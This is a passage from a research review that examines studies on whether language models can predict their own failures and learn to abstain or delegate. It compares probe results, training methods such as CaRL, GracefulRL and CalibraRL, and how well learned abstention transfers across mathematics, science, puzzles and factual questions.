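Zhang and colleagues studied four open reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of a mathematics question, before the model began reasoning, and trained linear classifiers on them to predict whether the model would solve the question. The classifiers were right on 96.7% to 98.9% of the test questions, half of which the model had solved.

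The models didn't use this information on their own. They never abstained on the questions they failed, and a system prompt encouraging them to say when they couldn't solve a question didn't change this. When the researchers instead used the classifier to decide when a model should stop and only outline an approach, the models did so on about 97% to 99% of the questions they would have failed. Accuracy fell by at most 3.1 percentage points.

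The classifiers' high accuracy doesn't show that they detected self-knowledge. Zhang and colleagues mixed questions from several competitions before splitting them at random into training and test sets, so a classifier could do well partly by detecting whether a question came from an easier or harder competition. The researchers acknowledge that the signals may partly reflect question difficulty. They analysed individual benchmarks and tested across benchmarks to address this, but still consider it an open question how far the signals reflect a general capability boundary.

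They also found that, among the questions a model solved, those closest to the classifier's dividing line took 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens as those further away. The hardest questions a model solves might fall near that line because the model has a sense of its own limits, or because the classifier measures only general difficulty.

The probe that Yang and colleagues compared with reinforcement learning gave much weaker results. For Qwen3-4B, its macro F1 was 0.71 in mathematics, where random decisions would score about 0.47, and 0.56 in science, where they would score about 0.50. The probe therefore found useful information in the activations for mathematics problems, but little for science problems.

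The untrained model's own confidence predicted whether it could answer a question even less well than the probe did. Yang and colleagues asked the model whether it could answer each question and measured its confidence by the probability it gave to "Yes". Macro F1 was 0.52 in mathematics and 0.53 in science. Reinforcement learning raised the mathematics score to 0.85, well above the probe's. Training may have taught the model to use information that the probe could not extract, or it may have created new information.

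*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado et al., 2025) also uses linear probes to predict accuracy from the question alone. But any such probe has the same problem as Zhang and colleagues' classifiers. A model's activations represent the question, so a probe can learn which questions are hard without finding anything the model represents about itself.

### How to separate the two views

Better evidence would come from problems on which a model differs from its peers. Researchers could measure the success rates of ten or more models of similar ability and choose problems that the model's peers solve about half the time. If the model itself solves some of these 90% of the time and others only 10% of the time, a sense of general difficulty won't help it tell the two groups apart. A model that knows its own ability should attempt many more of the problems it usually solves than of those it usually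 fails.

Even if a model passed that test, the result would not show how it did so. Training on labels from its own attempts gives a model a record of its strengths and weaknesses, from which it could learn that it usually fails at geometry, just as a teacher learns a pupil's weak subjects from marked homework. Its decisions would then be specific to its own ability, although it would have no special access to its own workings.

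Researchers can test for special access by giving another model the same record and comparing the two models' predictions. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) examined whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model can, and concluded that language models can learn about themselves by introspection. Applied to self-assessment, the test would train Qwen3-8B on the record of which problems Qwen3-4B solves, then compare its predictions on new problems with the 4B model's own. The test should also be run with the models' roles reversed, since the 8B model might be better at learning from records. If each model predicted itself better than the other could, the record alone would not explain the difference. Yang and colleagues' swap can't show this, because each of their models learned only from its own record.

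Researchers could also change a model's ability after it has learned when to delegate problems. For instance, they might train it to solve geometry problems without rewarding its decisions about whether to attempt them, then retest those decisions. If the model judges its current ability, it should start attempting the geometry problems it can now solve and keep delegating the other problems it can't. If it relies on general difficulty or an old record of its ability, it should keep delegating geometry problems it can now solve. A model that became more willing to attempt every kind of problem would not have learned its new limits.

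## Whether the learned limit carries over to other kinds of task

A model can learn from its own results that it usually fails at geometry, but that won't help it judge whether it can answer a chemistry question. For what it learns about its limits to carry over to other kinds of task, training must teach it something more general, such as how to recognize when its reasoning is going badly. Several groups have tested this by training a model on one kind of task and measuring when it abstains on another. Nearly all of their models had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters.

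### From Countdown to Sudoku, science and AIME

Guan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on Countdown with CaRL, the method that adds rewritten failures as examples of abstention. They then tested the model on Sudoku, AIME 2024 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Task | Correct, untrained | Correct, CaRL | Failures on which untrained model abstained | Failures on which CaRL model abstained |
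|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 59.7% | 61.0% | 35% | 93% |
| Sudoku | 46.9% | 46.3% | 11% | 57% |
| GPQA | 59.9% | 58.3% | 0% | 45% |
| AIME 2024 | 75.4% | 74.6% | 0% | 31% |

The abstention rate is 19% on GPQA and 8% on AIME. Each figure is twice the difference between the published accuracy and the published reliability score, which gives half credit for abstaining.

The CaRL model rarely abstained when it could have answered correctly. Abstaining at random on 19% of its GPQA responses would have lowered its accuracy from 59.9% to about 49%, but accuracy fell only to 58.3%. On AIME, with 30 problems and eight responses to each, the figures correspond to 19 abstentions and only two fewer correct answers than before training. All 19 abstentions could have come from three problems, so the AIME result is the least certain. On both tests, when the model didn't answer correctly, it still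 gave a wrong answer more often than it abstained.

The limit therefore carried over, but weakly. A model can check a finished Sudoku or Countdown solution against the rules, so a habit of checking and then admitting failure would help with both. It cannot check a GPQA answer this way. The puzzle prompts may also have been the only ones that invited the model to abstain, since the untrained model abstained on some puzzles but never on GPQA or AIME. If so, the results for GPQA and AIME understate the transfer.

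Guan and colleagues base their case on abstention rates instead. The CaRL model abstained in 37.2% of its responses on Countdown and 36.6% on Sudoku, and they conclude that this consistency shows "genuine capability boundary learning". But the model failed to solve 39% of the Countdown puzzles and 54% of the Sudokus. If it had abstained on exactly the puzzles it couldn't solve, it would have abstained much more often on Sudoku than on Countdown. A model that had only learned to abstain about 37% of the time, whatever the puzzle, would also show nearly equal rates. The small loss of accuracy is better evidence that the model had learned more than a fixed rate of abstention.

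The figure of 36.6% is also doubtful. The reliability score and the futile rate for the same model both imply that it abstained on about 30.6% of the Sudokus. Most of the other published Sudoku abstention rates have the same problem, including the 10.6% and 13.1% quoted earlier for the 8B model before and after training with a right-or-wrong reward. Its other scores imply about 5.6% and 8.4%.

After RFT on Countdown, by contrast, the 8B model abstained on nearly all the Sudokus and solved none. Guan and colleagues interpret this as a failure to generalise. The model may have started abstaining on Sudokus it could still solve, or it may have lost the ability to solve them, in which case abstaining was correct. Requiring it to answer every puzzle would show which. A loss of ability is plausible because RFT used a much higher learning rate.

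The 14B model trained with CaRL abstained on 64% of its Sudoku failures, slightly more than the 8B model's 57%, but its accuracy fell from 50.8% to 44.9%.

### Between mathematics, science and programming

Yang and colleagues tested transfer in both directions between mathematics and science. They took models that had learned to solve or delegate questions in one subject and scored their decisions in the other. The table gives macro F1 scores, and the SFT score in each row is the best from three kinds of SFT.

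| Trained on, tested on | Model | Untrained | Best SFT | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning on the tested subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Science, mathematics | Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics, science | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics, science | Qwen3-4B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

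Reinforcement learning did best in three of the four cases. After training on science, both models judged mathematics problems almost as well as if they had trained on mathematics. Transfer from mathematics to science was less reliable, and for the 4B model SFT did slightly better than reinforcement learning.

The learned limit may carry over more easily to the mathematics test because a model can do fairly well there by recognising that competition problems are harder than school arithmetic, as the shuffling test showed. The science questions all come from one benchmark, and a model may fail them because it lacks a particular fact. Practice on mathematics wouldn't teach it to notice that.

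SFT also looks better here than when models were tested on the subject they had trained on. The 4B model scored 0.75 in mathematics after label-only SFT on science, compared with 0.41 after label-only SFT on mathematics, probably because training on science labels did less damage to its ability to answer mathematics questions. With less damage, reinforcement learning's lead over the best SFT shrinks to 0.03 for the 4B model.

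The researchers also tested a bigger change of task, from mathematics or science to the 722 programming problems used in the comparison with OLMoE, but this time only with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Training | Attempted | Average success rate | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 100% | 56% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Mathematics | 83% | 58% | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Science | 87% | 57% | 0.58 |
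| Qwen3-4B | None | 100% | 68% | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 92% | 68% | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-4B | Science | 89% | 68% | 0.63 |

Training on either subject improved the models' decisions about whether to attempt or delegate a problem, without making them worse at programming. But every trained model still attempted far more problems than it could solve. The untrained 1.7B model's score of 0.36 implies that it could solve about 56% of the problems, which matches its average success rate. If the share of solvable problems also matches the average success rate for the trained models, they couldn't solve roughly 80% of the problems they delegated. However, they delegated only a fifth to a third of all the problems they couldn't solve.

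The lenient labels in mathematics might explain some of this overconfidence, but the models trained on science, where the labels were stricter, attempted about as many programming problems as those trained on mathematics.

### Questions that have no answer

Arora and colleagues trained their 4B model on mathematics with GracefulRL, then tested it on 8,220 questions from AbstentionBench. The questions came from fields such as medicine, history and ethics, and 44.7% of them were unanswerable. All of the model's training problems had answers, so it had not been trained to spot unanswerable questions.

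The F1 score for abstaining, averaged over the datasets, rose from 0.472 with the second most optimistic instruction to 0.677 with the most cautious one. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an instruction-tuned model of the same size, scored 0.590. The mathematics training therefore produced a form of caution that applies well outside mathematics, although its effect varied between datasets.

Part of the rise may come from the model abstaining more often rather than more accurately. If 44.7% of questions are unanswerable, a model that abstains on every question has a precision of 0.447 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of about 0.62. That is higher than the instruction-tuned model's score and not far below GracefulRL's best. The comparison is rough because the published scores are averages over datasets with different shares of unanswerable questions.

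The researchers also counted abstentions differently in the two models, looking for an exact "I don't know" from GracefulRL but using a language model to judge the instruction-tuned model's responses. GracefulRL's prompt offered that reply and told the model to avoid guessing, and the same instructions might have made the instruction-tuned model more cautious too.

Even a fair win on this benchmark would be limited evidence that a model knows its own limits. Arora and colleagues point out that the benchmark divides questions only into answerable and unanswerable, so a model that rightly abstains on an answerable but very hard problem is marked wrong. Suppose 45 of 100 questions have no answer and a model can solve 30 of the other 55. If it knows its limits perfectly, it abstains on the 45 and on the 25 it can't solve, and its F1 is 0.78. If it abstains only on the 45 and guesses on the 25,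 it gets a perfect score.

### When training removes abstention

Zhou and colleagues found almost no transfer. They trained Qwen2.5 models on TimeQA, whose questions concern facts that change over time, and tested them on three other datasets that included unanswerable questions. One of these, SQuAD, is close to the training task, since in both the model answers questions about a text it is given.

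| Model | Training on Easy questions | Abstained when there was no answer (of 1,531) | Abstained when there was an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 1,266 | 1,047 |
| 1.5B | SFT | 1,052 | 665 |
| 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 11 | 4 |
| 7B | None | 193 | 19 |
| 7B | SFT | 1,062 | 330 |

Nearly half of the untrained 1.5B model's abstentions were on questions that had an answer, but reinforcement learning almost eliminated abstention instead of making it more selective. Abstention also nearly disappeared on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and on HellaSwag, which tests common sense. On each, the trained model abstained on fewer than ten of about 240 unanswerable questions.

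SFT did better at 7B. After SFT, the model abstained on 69% of unanswerable SQuAD questions, up from 13%, and about three-quarters of its abstentions were correct. Guan and colleagues found the reverse on Sudoku, where reinforcement learning transferred and supervised learning did not. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the ability to abstain is hard to generalise, which fits their reinforcement learning results better than the SFT result at 7B.

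The reward helps explain why reinforcement learning did so badly. In its main version, an exactly correct answer earns 2 and a correct "No Answer" only 1, while a needless abstention, or an answer to a question that has none, earns nothing. Let u be the chance that a question has no answer, and v the model's average reward for answering when there is one. Abstaining is then better only when

u > (1 − u)v.

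Only 12.4% of the Easy training questions had no answer, so a model that couldn't identify them would do better by always answering than by always abstaining, provided v was above 0.124/0.876, or 0.14. With half the questions unanswerable, always abstaining would be better unless v was above 1. Consistent with this, the model largely ignored abstention when trained on the original mix and, as described earlier, always abstained after training on the half-and-half mix.

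### Transfer between sets of factual questions

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made the reward for abstaining depend on how well the model does on each question. The model either answers from five Wikipedia passages or replies "I don't know". The algorithm counts the correct and wrong answers in each group of attempts at a question and uses these counts to estimate the probability that the model's accuracy on that question is below one half. The reward for abstaining rises with this probability, from −0.5 to +0.5.

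If a group contains two correct answers and six wrong ones, for example, the estimated probability is 0.91 and the reward for abstaining is 0.41. With six correct and two wrong, the probability is 0.09 and the reward for abstaining is −0.41. The reward for answering depends on the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote. It ranges from 0.5 to 1 for a correct answer and from −1.5 to −1 for a wrong one, and is lowest for confident errors.

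The researchers trained separate versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three question sets and tested each version on all three. They measured effective reliability, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The version trained on TriviaQA scored 9.70 on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, but −1.38 on HotpotQA, where answers require combining several facts. That is slightly worse than the 0 a model would score by always abstaining. The versions trained on the other two sets scored above 0 on all three.

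Those scores look better when compared with the untrained model's. When prompted to abstain if unsure, the untrained model scored −9.11 on Natural Questions and −11.61 on HotpotQA, while versions trained on those datasets scored 14.40 and 5.14. Training on TriviaQA therefore closed about 80% of the gap on Natural Questions and 61% on HotpotQA. Some of this improvement may come from better use of the passages rather than better judgement about when to abstain.

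TriviaQA may also have given the model too little practice at abstaining. The published scores imply that the trained model abstained on about 24% of the TriviaQA questions, while versions trained on the other two sets abstained on more than 60% of the questions in their own sets. A model that has learned to answer most questions could easily answer too many on a harder set.

It isn't clear that CalibraRL's elaborate reward caused the transfer, because a simple three-outcome reward was not tested across sets. On the sets used for training, the simple reward gave the Llama model nearly the same average effective reliability as CalibraRL (21.9 against 21.8), although CalibraRL did better with a Qwen model. Adding a supervised stage that taught the model to say "I don't know" lowered CalibraRL's average to 16.9, so not every kind of SFT preparation brings the benefit that Wang and colleagues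 found.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, asked models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to state their confidence before reasoning and again after answering. Training compares the first number with the share of attempts at the question that succeeded, and the second with whether that answer was right. Both comparisons use squared error, as in RLCR.

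For the first number, the average success rate is a steadier target than a single result. Suppose a model solves a problem in five of eight attempts and states a confidence of 0.6 each time. If the target is the result of each attempt, the penalty is 0.16 when the model succeeds and 0.36 when it fails. If the target is the average of 0.625, the penalty is always about 0.0006. Both targets would favour the same honest estimate in the long run, but using the average removes luck from the reward.

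On a mathematics test, CALIBER cut the 7B model's calibration error by 52.5% compared with the best method that asks for confidence only once. It also had the lowest calibration error and Brier score of the methods compared on GPQA and TriviaQA, which cover other subjects. Finlay and colleagues call it only competitive on SimpleQA, the short factual questions on which commercial models were overconfident. Matching each confidence to its own target helped most on unfamiliar subjects. But the best of several methods can still give inaccurate confidence, and low calibration error doesn't guarantee good discrimination between right and wrong answers.

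### What separates success from failure

The clearest difference between the studies is the reward. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, which had the worst transfer, the reward gave the model no reason to abstain on questions that were merely too hard for it. CaRL, GracefulRL, CalibraRL and Yang and colleagues' method all reward abstaining or delegating based on the model's own successes and failures, and all showed some transfer. Zhou and colleagues' result also supports Ravikumar's claim that a habit of answering spreads to other tasks, although the Sudoku results gave that claim little support.

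Model size explains less of the difference in results. Zhou and colleagues' reinforcement-trained model had only 1.5 billion parameters, but Yang and colleagues' 1.7B model transferred well, and it transferred better from mathematics to science than their 4B model.

Broader training may help a learned limit carry over to other kinds of task. CaRL was trained on one kind of puzzle and detected fewer than half of its failures on GPQA and AIME. Yang and colleagues' science questions covered four subjects, and training on them transferred to mathematics better than training on mathematics transferred to science. But the studies also used different tests, and none of them varied the breadth of training while keeping the reward, the model and the number of examples the same.

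In several of the successful cases, models seem to have kept much of their ability to pick out tasks they would fail, but to have abstained at the wrong rate. Yang and colleagues' models mostly delegated programming problems they could not solve, but they delegated too few problems. CaRL lost few correct answers by abstaining on GPQA, but most of its errors remained. Damani and colleagues' results with RLCR follow the same pattern. When their model moved from HotpotQA to other question sets, its discrimination hardly changed, but its calibration error rose sharply.

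This kind of failure is easier to repair than a complete loss of judgement. If a model states its confidence, developers can test the model on a sample of the new tasks and adjust the confidence level below which it abstains. A model that only answers or abstains has no such cut-off, though developers can use GracefulRL's instructions to make it more cautious, with less precision.
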